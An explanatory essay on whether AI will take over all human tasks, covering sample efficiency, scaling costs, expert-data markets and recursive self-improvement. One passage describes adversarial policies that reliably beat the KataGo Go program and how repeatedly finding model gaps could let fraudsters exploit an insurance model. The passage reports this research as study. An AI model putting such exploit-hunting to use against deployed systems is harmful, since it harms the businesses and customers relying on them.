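# Whether current AI systems will take over all human tasks: narrow skills, learning from scratch and sample efficiency

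## What the question means and how AI systems learn

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already write software, draft documents and answer questions that people used to take to a specialist. Researchers, economists and AI companies disagree about whether systems like today's will take over all human tasks. "Take over" here means doing the work in place of people, not seizing power.

Much of the disagreement comes from a difference in how people and machines learn. A new clerk at an insurance office learns the job in a few weeks, from dozens of cases and a colleague's corrections. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has to train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime before it can handle its first claim. But the finished model is a file of numbers, so its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Every copy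 has all the skill of the original, whereas the next clerk has to learn the job from scratch.

Some people conclude from this that AI learns too slowly and too narrowly to take over all human tasks soon. Others expect machines to take over most or all tasks within years, because even very inefficient training only has to succeed once. A third group thinks that current systems will fall short but that a different kind of learner could suddenly succeed, perhaps one that plans and practises inside a world model (a learned simulation of how an environment responds).

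*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the AI company Anthropic, asked people how much of their present job AI could handle by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff said 80% or more, a threshold that still falls short of the whole job, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's staff see new models early, but they also do unusual jobs and have a stake in the answer, so the gap doesn't show who is right.

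### Many tasks, every task, any new task

People who say AI will do human work may mean that it will do many tasks, that it will do every task people now do, or that it will be able to learn any new task that arises. These claims need very different evidence.

The claim that AI can do "many tasks" is the easiest to support. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to sort the 18,786 work tasks in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. GPT-4 classified 62.6% of them as tasks where a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. That is a model's estimate, and saving a tenth of the time leaves a person doing the rest. Other tests report a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A long time horizon in programming is impressive, but it doesn't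 show that a model can do "every task", because it measures the length of tasks rather than their range.

The claim that AI will take over every task is false if even one task remains for people. The 2024 paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI with human breadth) models an economy in which tasks vary in complexity and machines can do everything below a rising threshold. If there is a most complex task, machines can eventually do every task. If complexity has no upper limit, machines do more and more, but some tasks always remain for people. Even then, in the model, labor can become less scarce, so AI could upend the economy without taking over every task.

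The claim that AI can do "any new task" is a claim about learning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether they require AI that can already do tasks or AI that can learn to do them. It also sorts them by scope: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. A system could perform every task in O\*NET today and still be unable to learn a task invented next year. Another could be excellent at learning but not have learned anything yet.

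Taking over all human tasks requires the ability to do "every task", but not strictly "any new task", since the imaginary O\*NET machine would qualify on the day of the test. As work changed, it would soon stop qualifying unless it learned new skills on the job or its developers retrained it fast enough. One of the main disagreements among the three groups is whether retraining would be enough.

Tasks also differ from occupations. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) lists 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks for the edition of O\*NET it uses, or about 18.5 tasks per occupation. Software that drafts all of the insurance clerk's letters has automated a task, but the clerk still has a job if angry customers want to talk to a person. Counting by occupation can therefore mislead badly. As *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts, the economists Frey and Osborne had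 experts rate whole US occupations and put 47% of them at high risk of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the mix of tasks inside each occupation, and their estimates for OECD countries were lower, at 9–14%. Workers who use AI also seem to use it for only part of their work. According to Anthropic usage data cited in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), at least some workers in 36% of occupations were using AI for a quarter or more of their tasks in early 2025.

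The wording of the question changes experts' forecasts by decades. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asked when machines could be built to do the same for any occupation. The forecasts for occupations were much later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers, still found a gap of more than sixty years. In the newest round, answered in December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2042 and all occupations by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

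This is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every occupation. The survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though it suspects that definitions and framing play a part. I would not put much weight on either date, and the answers are almost two years old.

### How developers build a current system

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers begin by setting the parameters at random, so the model at first produces gibberish.

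Pretraining comes next and is the first and broadest stage of training. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program checks which token came next and computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The program then works out which direction of change in each parameter would shrink the penalty, and adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction. With enough text, the model gets good at predicting contracts, recipes and proofs, which requires it to pick up a fair amount about law, cooking and mathematics.

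A pretrained model continues text, so when given a question, it may well produce five more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further on expert examples of requests paired with good answers. The model is still learning to predict text, but from a much smaller and more carefully chosen selection.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and each attempt is scored. The score might depend on whether a program passes its tests, or on whether people prefer one chat answer to another. Training then makes the attempts that scored well more likely. This lets a model find methods that no expert showed it, as long as there is a way to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

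After that the developers release the model, and its parameters stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its parameters.

A model can still adapt within a conversation without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. If a scientist pastes last year's paper into a chat and asks for help with a follow-up, the model can use the paper's notation and methods at once. In a new conversation, the scientist has to paste the paper again, unless the system saved notes on it.

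Continual learning means gaining lasting skills and knowledge after the main training is over. Someone who can already drive learns to parallel park, keeps the skill for years and doesn't forget how to steer. Neural networks have trouble with this because training on something new tends to damage what they learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. To add a skill, developers can retrain a model from the start, or they can continue from its existing parameters and mix old material with the new. Transformer therefore goes a bit too far in comparing current models to a driver who must repeat the whole course to learn parking. But developers do have to run the training, because the model does not gain lasting skills by itself while people use it.

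### Three meanings of "from scratch"

People on all sides say that machines learn "from scratch", by which they may mean that training starts from random parameters, that it uses no human data, or that the learner starts again for each task.

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned board games by playing against itself, fits all of these descriptions. Its parameters started at random values, it had the rules but no human games to study, and DeepMind trained it anew for chess, shogi and Go. A language model given a new task fits none of them, because its parameters have already been shaped by pretraining, mostly on text that people wrote, and it draws on the same skills for every task. How slowly AlphaZero learned chess is therefore weak evidence of how slowly a language model will learn claims handling.

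The phrase "learning from scratch" is most useful when it means starting from random settings, with no skill or knowledge carried over from earlier training. Pretraining is learning from scratch in this sense, even though it uses human text. The opposite is learning with prior knowledge, which is whatever a learner brings to a new task from evolution, upbringing or earlier training. The insurance clerk, for example, spent twenty years learning to read, count and deal with people before the first day at work.

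### Sample efficiency, and intelligence as efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one learner codes invoices with 95% accuracy after 20 examples and another needs 2,000, the first is 100 times as sample-efficient at that task and level.

Sample efficiency depends on how many examples a system needs to learn, which is separate from how much computing, electricity or money it uses. A program could go over the same 20 invoices a million times, using a great deal of computing and electricity, and still be very sample-efficient. Similarly, if training a model costs $100 million and a million copies are put to work, the training costs $100 per copy, no matter how many examples it took. Sample efficiency matters most where examples are rare, or where each attempt is expensive or could hurt someone.

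Tests can blur the distinction. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. The designers chose the number of actions to stand for data, time, computing and risk. It is a reasonable proxy for data and risk, but a much weaker one for computing, because a system can do any amount of calculation between moves.

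The best-known definition of intelligence based on this idea comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account prior knowledge, experience and generalization difficulty, which is how far a task departs from what the learner has practised. Roughly, his formula divides generalization difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, weights the result by the value of the skill, and averages over tasks. A learner scores high by becoming good at unfamiliar tasks with little prior knowledge or experience. Skill alone doesn't count because, according to ARC Prize, the organization that runs Chollet's tests, developers can "buy" it with unlimited training data.

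Chollet does not present this as the only correct definition, and there are decent reasons to reject it. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, criticizes the formula. It defines generalization difficulty as the length of the shortest program that turns the best training-time solution into one that works in the test, divided by the length of the shortest program for the test solution itself. Those lengths depend on the programming language. If they are 1 and 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million units longer, they become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the same task has a difficulty of almost 1. Also, no program can compute such lengths in general. I think these problems make the formula unusable for measurement but don't undermine the verbal definition. Gurevich accepts that acquiring skill efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence,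 but doubts that it is all of intelligence. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom he consulted, asked which real-world phenomenon Chollet's model is supposed to capture.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn better than adults, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. He adds that learning curves can cross, as when one student is ahead until both know 90% of the material and the other then overtakes. This second point seems right to me, and it also applies to sample efficiency, which can only be compared at a stated level of skill. A weaker objection is that the definition would rank AI far above people, because machines can absorb hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time. Absorbing data quickly is speed, and a learner that needs that many data points may be very inefficient in Chollet's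 sense.

Chollet's measure may not settle who does the work, because an employer pays for skill and may not care how much data the developer used to produce it. A machine could do every task that people now do and still count as unintelligent by this measure, if each skill had taken an enormous amount of data. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* similarly argues that a current language model might find something new in a field of mathematics even if a mathematician might learn that field more efficiently.

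## The case that current AI stays narrow and slow to become useful

Even if employers don't care how much data a skill took, someone still has to find the data. People who expect AI to stay narrow think that, for most work, nobody will. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A machine needs a great deal of data or practice to learn each skill.
2. For most of the skills that people use at work, little data exists.
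3. Work keeps changing, so a skill that a machine learned last year goes out of date.
4. What a machine learns does not carry far beyond the situations in its training data.
5. Machines therefore gain skills one at a time, and never cover all tasks.

This case depends mainly on the premise that AI skills don't transfer far beyond the tasks they were learned on. If a model that had learned to handle car insurance claims could handle flood claims after reading the policy, it would hardly matter that nobody had collected thousands of flood claims. The case also depends on an unstated assumption that developers can't produce the missing data themselves. If they can, machines could still slowly come to do every task by gaining skills one at a time.

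### The older version: machines that know too little

The complaint that AI stays narrow is much older than language models. In 1984 the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* recounts that by 1998 he had conceded that this had not happened, and explained that an algorithm for a specialized task such as chess does not adapt easily to other tasks.

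Douglas Lenat, who had built a well-known learning program called Eurisko, called the lack of a store of common-sense knowledge "the major bottleneck" to machines acquiring knowledge for themselves in *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989). His remedy was Cyc, a database of everyday facts that people entered by hand. To record that Bob works as an engineer, for example, they linked an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers. Lenat planned to have them add facts until Cyc had enough to read and ask questions for itself.

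The economist Robin Hanson found this plausible. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on his long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes him as arguing that the main reason AI learned slowly was that it knew so little. He said earlier researchers had been "too comfortable starting every project over from scratch". Yudkowsky replied that Cyc knew almost nothing about the real world. He argued that very little understanding would remain if someone replaced all its English names with random symbols.

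In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson also put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several. Slow learning alone doesn't imply such a long wait. He argued that most innovation consists of many small steps, that intelligence probably consists of many tools that are each less than fully general, and that the current boom looked like earlier ones. If AI could arrive at any moment, with an average wait of 200 years, it would have a 1-in-200 chance of arriving next year. But if the field advances by small steps and has taken seventy years to get halfway, the chance of finishing in the next five is much smaller. The weak point of this argument is that "halfway" was a guess. Hanson accepted that evidence of single innovations making a big difference could change his view, and pretraining on text is a plausible example of such an innovation.

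Pretraining gave machines much of the knowledge that Lenat's staff had been typing in. According to the retrospective, language models have far surpassed Cyc and do not need its database. Lenat therefore seems to have been right that machines needed more knowledge, but wrong about how they would get it. Developers also no longer start every project from scratch, because they can adapt one pretrained network to many uses. Hanson had expected this kind of sharing, and Yudkowsky had not.

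Text only covers what people have written down, though. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that professional work depends on knowing how a task is done and how a particular company does it, and that no model inherently has this knowledge. Foody runs Mercor, which sells such knowledge to AI developers, so he has an interest in this being true, but the argument is plausible. For example, an insurer's unwritten habit of phoning elderly customers before rejecting a claim won't be in any pretraining text.

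Lenat's theory also implied that a machine that knew a lot would learn quickly. In-context learning partly supports this, but its effects end with the conversation, and adding a lasting skill still seems to take a lot of training.

### Bouchard's five arguments

In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard argues that more data and computing can't make up for slow learning. Bouchard estimates that people learn the video game StarCraft II more than 2,500 times faster than DeepMind's AlphaStar program did.

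Bouchard first argues that scaling up reinforcement learning much further would take more electricity than the world generates. Bouchard then argues that a general intelligence would need to see, but models can't learn from video in anything like the way they learn from text. Bouchard regards this as an unsolved research problem that more data and computing wouldn't fix.

The most concrete argument is that some tasks have little training data. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy exist, because of privacy, and professors of clinical psychology already have trouble showing their students real sessions. A learner that needs a thousand times as many examples as a student would have much more trouble. Bouchard adds the examples of private business negotiations and factory tools that appear in few or no videos.

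Bouchard then argues that having a skill includes being able to adapt it. A StarCraft professional who meets a bizarre new strategy might lose five games and then work out how to counter it, which a model with fixed parameters cannot do. Since nearly every job changes, a model that needs vast amounts of data for each change will always be behind. On this view, AI can't take over AI research either, because research changes more than almost any other job.

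The final argument is that models generalize badly even where data is plentiful and the task stays the same. Bouchard claimed that language models, though trained on millions of books and answering billions of prompts a day, had not produced a single correct new idea in any academic field.

Bouchard concludes that the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is significantly less than 1 in 1,000. In a later edit, Bouchard estimates the chance by the end of 2034 at significantly less than 1 in 5,000.

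The arguments don't support numbers this extreme. They concern the scaling of current methods, so they leave out the chance that someone finds a better way for machines to learn. Bouchard says that nobody has any idea when researchers will solve learning from video, which hardly justifies a probability of one in a thousand. Multiplying the chances of overcoming each obstacle would understate the chance of overcoming them all, because the obstacles aren't independent. If video, missing data, adaptation and generalization each had a one-in-five chance of being solved by 2032, multiplying would give 1 in 625. But a machine that could learn from a handful of examples would cope with both scarce data and changing work, and would probably generalize better too. The forecast should depend mostly on the chance of that one advance, about which Bouchard offers little evidence.

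### What more reinforcement learning would cost

The electricity figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares two ways of using more computing power on a language model. Developers can do more reinforcement learning before release, or let the released model write out longer reasoning before it answers.

His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on the AIME mathematics competition. With 100 times as much computing used to answer the questions, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much used for reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. That is about half the gain, so going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning would take two hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times the computing. A later graph for OpenAI's o3 fits this, with a rise from about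 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then asks what it would take to match the step from one GPT model to the next, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each step used about 100 times more computing for pretraining. Two earlier studies suggest that getting the same benefit when the model answers takes about 1,000 times more computing, or three orders of magnitude. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude, so it would take six, or a million times more computing.

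Developers could multiply the computing used for reinforcement learning many times over while it was a tiny part of the total. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the computing used for pretraining adds only about 9% to the total. But when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which the two stages used about the same amount of computing. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips in one data center. Using a million times as much computing would take a million such data centers and five years of the world's electricity.

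Bouchard repeats these figures but calls the resulting gain modest and says a user might not notice it. By Ord's calculation, the gain would be similar to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which people did notice.

The calculation also makes some large assumptions. The main graphs cover one subject and one company's models. OpenAI left the numbers off the computing axis of the original o1 graph, but Ord's later version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a labeled copy that confirms the hundredfold range. One of the two studies behind the conversion to GPT-sized steps used board games. The final figures assume that neither chips nor training methods improve.

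Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research organization that tracks AI progress, argues that the evidence is thin. It cites an experiment in which a better method of reinforcement learning gave more than twice the slope of an older one, though with far less computing than o1 or o3 used. If the slope doubled at full scale, the extra computing needed would fall by half its orders of magnitude, so a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 times more computing instead of a million times more. On Ord's other assumptions, the electricity needed would fall from five years of world output to about half a percent of one year's.

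That would still take a thousand data centers the size of Grok 4's, so Ord could be right that the cheap gains are ending. Bouchard's claim that further scaling is "physically impossible" would be wrong.

Ord himself draws a milder conclusion. The later version of his essay allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he says he is describing the limits of current methods and not ruling out new ones. He expects appreciable slowing from 2027 and thinks scaling's contribution to AI progress might roughly halve.

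Ord also did not calculate how much training a model needs to learn another job. His figures are for improving a model overall, and they do not show how many examples it would need to learn claims handling. His remark in the same discussion that reinforcement learning works best on skills where a computer can check the result, and that companies only train models on the skills they care about, better supports the case that AI stays narrow. He therefore thinks benchmark scores have become a worse guide to everything they do not measure.

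### Buying skills from experts

If the data for a skill doesn't exist, developers can pay people to make it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcast host, argues that much of the recent progress in AI has come from doing this. He points to the job advertisements of the companies that supply the data. These companies are looking for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to write exemplary market research.

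By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. He also notes that freely downloadable models trail the best private ones by only about four months. Rivals can collect training data by questioning a leading model but can't extract its developer's technical tricks that way, so he infers that data is what drives progress. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since rivals can also learn those tricks by reading each other's papers and hiring each other's staff.

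The trade in expert data is large. Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024 and its competitor Scale AI had $870 million, according to PYMNTS's *Surge AI Reportedly Targeting $1 Billion in First-Ever Fundraise*. Reuters's *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (2025) reported, citing sources, that Surge was seeking a valuation above $15 billion.

The most detailed figures are for Mercor. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. These numbers come from a financial document seen by the news site The Information, as relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). In July, Foody claimed that revenue was running at $2 billion a year, double the rate four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Contractors reportedly receive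 60–70% of what Mercor bills, or more than $4 million a day.

In November Mercor announced $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion, and Foody claimed a network of more than five million paid experts. At July's total rate of pay, that averages less than a dollar a day per expert, so most of them can't be doing much work.

These sums are good evidence that new skills still take a lot of data, since AI companies probably wouldn't pay so much for data their models didn't need. They are also evidence that companies can buy data that is missing. If Mercor's customers spread $2 billion a year evenly over the roughly 18,800 tasks in O\*NET, they would spend about $106,000 per task each year with this one supplier. This estimate is crude, because companies do the same task in different ways and most of the money goes to a few valuable fields. Still, it suggests that companies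 could reduce the shortage of data for most skills by paying for more.

Companies can also pay for AI systems to practice. Mercor acquired Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications so that AI systems can practice office work. Other skills will be harder to practice. Actors can play patients for a model that is learning psychotherapy, but real patients may behave differently, and it could take months to find out whether the treatment helped.

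Patel does not conclude that automation will fail. He says developers can train AI in advance for the common tasks of accountants and analysts, and spread the cost over many uses. He thinks jobs differ in how often they involve problems that nobody could have trained for, and that in software engineering such problems come up daily. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. AI companies hope to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a more sample-efficient way to learn. Patel leaves open whether that would work.

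### Whether language models have had new ideas

Bouchard's claim that language models had produced no correct new idea was already false in November 2025. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) had a language model write many short programs. Other software scored the results and returned the best programs to the model for improvement. One target was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points that can be placed in a grid, three positions wide in every dimension, with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and the search found one with 512. Anyone with a computer can check that the set is valid.

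The results of 2026 give a skeptic less reason to say that the scoring software did the important part. In January, AI systems solved problem 728 on a list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 helped to find the argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle system produced a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had done the work more or less autonomously, after feedback on an initial attempt. He knew of no earlier publication of the result, though people had proved similar results by similar methods.

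Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still had to judge whether the result was new and whether the formal statement captured what Erdős meant. His wording was loose, so mathematicians had to reconstruct the intended question.

A month later, a group of mathematicians ran an exercise called First Proof. They published ten questions from their own unpublished research and held back the answers for about a week. OpenAI at first thought its model had probably solved six. After the official answers came out, it accepted that one of the six was wrong and, based on expert feedback, said at least five attempts were likely to be correct. Expert opinion is a weaker check than a Lean proof, and the withdrawn answer shows that a company can mistake its model's incorrect proof for a correct one.

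So language models can produce correct ideas that were not in their training data, and their skills transfer further than Bouchard allowed. But mathematics suits them unusually well, because a model can practice on endless problems and software can often check the answers with little effort. If missing data is the main obstacle, we would expect models to succeed in mathematics first, and a new proof doesn't show that a model could come up with a better treatment for depression.

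### Beating a program that cannot adapt

Bouchard also claims that people can learn how a fixed system plays and start beating it. Bouchard admits that the evidence for this with AlphaStar, a conjecture by some top players, is anecdotal. The board game Go is a better test, because programs have beaten the best human players since 2016 and researchers have documented how those programs can lose.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program purely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, whose parameters they kept fixed. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, without playing Go well in any ordinary sense. It let KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounded KataGo's ring of stones from the outside. KataGo did not detect the threat to the ring until it was too late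 to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and a member of the team, learned the strategy and won 14 games out of 15 without computer help during play.

This supports Bouchard on one point. KataGo, a superhuman program, had a gap that a decent club player would have spotted, and it kept losing in the same way because it could not learn from its defeats. But a machine found the weakness, after more than a million games, and a person then copied the machine. People had not found it by adapting to KataGo over the years.

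KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by adding positions of this type to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defense, as well as repeated training against new attackers and a different kind of neural network. Some of the defenses stopped known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers, which won between 78% and 91% of their games.

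These gaps matter more in work where someone is looking for them. Insurance fraudsters are, and if they found a type of false claim that a model always approved, they could send it to every insurer using that model until the developers retrained it. They could then look for another. Nobody has much reason to attack a model that turns old documents into Word files, so it could have equally strange gaps and still do the job.

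## The case that AI will soon do most human tasks without learning like people

People who expect AI to do most human work soon can accept that machines learn slowly and have strange gaps in their abilities. A company that wants its old documents converted to Word format has little reason to care how many examples the model needed. Proponents argue that developers can train AI in advance for common tasks, since one expensive training run serves every copy of the model. For the remaining tasks, they propose using AI to automate AI research, so that the automated researchers can look for a better way to learn.

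The first step could be right and the second wrong, in which case AI would do a great deal of human work but never all of it.

### One training run, many copies

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person with a strange learning disability who has to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who would grow old with most of the reading still to do and could only work on one project at a time. A model can do all that reading during training, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

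Let F be the cost of training a model for a task, w the cost of having a person do the task once, and c the cost of having the model do it once. Doing the task N times costs wN with people and F + cN with the model. The model is cheaper once N is greater than F/(w − c).

In an example with invented numbers, insurers pay clerks $50 to handle a simple car claim, a model does it for $2, and training the model costs $10 million. Each claim saves $48, so the training pays for itself after about 208,000 claims. If insurers handle a million of these claims a year, that takes about two and a half months. They would save this money even if the model needed a thousand times as many examples as a clerk to learn the task.

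One firm might handle 500 claims a year under its own unusual policy for vintage boats. At the same prices, the model would save the firm $24,000 a year, so recovering $10 million would take about 417 years. To break even within a year, F would have to fall to $24,000. If the policy stayed the same for five years, the firm could afford $120,000, which is still almost 99% less than $10 million.

The result also depends on c, which has to include the cost of checking the model's work. If a clerk's time to check each car claim costs $30, c rises to $32 and the training pays off only after about 556,000 claims. If checking costs $48 or more a claim, the training never pays off.

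*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* counts 18,786 tasks in O\*NET. Covering all of them at $10 million each would cost about $188 billion. That is roughly ninety times what Mercor was earning per year in July 2026, though not an absurd sum if the model then did most of the work in the economy. The estimate is weak because O\*NET's tasks are broad. It might list claims handling as one task even if cars and vintage boats needed separate training. The actual cost therefore depends on how much training for one task helps with others, and so does the case for narrow AI.

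### Automating AI research

The second step is a plan to lower F. If a better learning method cut F from $10 million to $100,000, the break-even point in the example would fall from 208,000 claims to about 2,100. Someone would only have to discover the method once, and it would make every later task cheaper to learn. AI research could therefore be worth automating even though few people do it and no two projects are alike, because the discovery would be worth far more than the researchers' wages.

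Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says this could lead to a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement. It thinks AI has not reached this point and may never do so, but could get there before most institutions are ready. Anthropic says its model Claude can already carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person, but is still much worse at choosing goals.

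In the piece, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that this weakness may matter less than it seems. Big ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at that. Even if Claude never learns to judge which problems are worth working on, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

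This is a decent argument for faster AI progress in general but a weaker one for the second step, because learning as efficiently as people do might take one of the big ideas. Anthropic describes a similar scenario, in which progress stalls and only a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer, restarts it, but considers this unlikely. It thinks AI development is more likely to become largely automatic while people still set the direction, and that full self-improvement could plausibly follow. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a stake in people believing this. Cheap experiments could also help with big ideas, since researchers could test more of them.

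Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's internal goal was to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and that it might fail completely to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. Companies set such targets partly to motivate staff and investors.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, treats the automation of programming as the first milestone, reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's scenarios, AI then takes over the rest of AI research, and each generation of models helps build a better one. University researchers take the possibility seriously too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers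 an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whether the process can sustain itself

METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, points out that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean anything from AI giving its developers some help to AI developing itself without people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask more precisely whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing.

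In their model, better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They directly change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps researchers find it. The economists describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each route and add the results. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

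Suppose, with invented numbers again, that algorithms improve by 1%. This directly speeds up discovery by 0.2% and makes AI 0.5% more capable. Each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 1.2%, so the more capable AI adds another 0.6%. The total is 0.8%, less than the initial 1%, so progress gradually slows. If AI became more useful to researchers, and each 1% of capability sped up discovery by 2% instead, the total would be 1.2% and progress would accelerate.

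For their actual estimate, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for AI models. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore still too weak, but it has been getting stronger, and the economists don't rule out that it will reach that threshold soon. In the METR note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also list possible bottlenecks, including data, computing and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

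The paper's distinction between narrow and broad capabilities matters more here than its estimate. AI could get extremely good at speeding up algorithms without getting much better at psychotherapy or negotiation, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster. AI research could then accelerate rapidly while most other work stayed the same.

Something similar could happen within AI research. The economists expect AI to help more with making existing models run efficiently than with designing new architectures, which are expensive to test. A learner that needs far less data would probably require a new architecture. If two processes each take half the computing in a training run, and AI nearly eliminates the computing that one of them needs, the whole run becomes only twice as efficient. Further progress then depends on the other process, a pattern the economists call a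 growth spurt.

They also consider that the shortage of data could hold AI back, but cite earlier work arguing that most progress in algorithms has been in getting more out of the same data. The first step of the argument can also support the second, because the money that AI companies earn from common tasks pays for more data and chips.

Even a self-sustaining process takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the generation time, which is how long it takes to build a better AI and put it to work on the next one. Capabilities can only approach infinity by a fixed date if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes six months, and the first doubles capability, the second triples it, the third quadruples it and so on, growth is faster than exponential, but capability is still finite on any given date.

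Forecasters are fairly doubtful about a big speed-up in AI progress. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with unusual skill at prediction, gave 8%. The estimate was 18% for scenarios where AI beats human researchers at projects lasting a month.

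### Forecasts of general automation

The AI Impacts surveys have used the same two questions for years, so they are the best record of how opinion has moved. The date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio. The equivalent date for all occupations was 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the newest round. All these dates assume that science continues without major disruption.

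Only 10% of the researchers invited to the newest survey replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the team drew its list from. Those researchers might well have given earlier dates.

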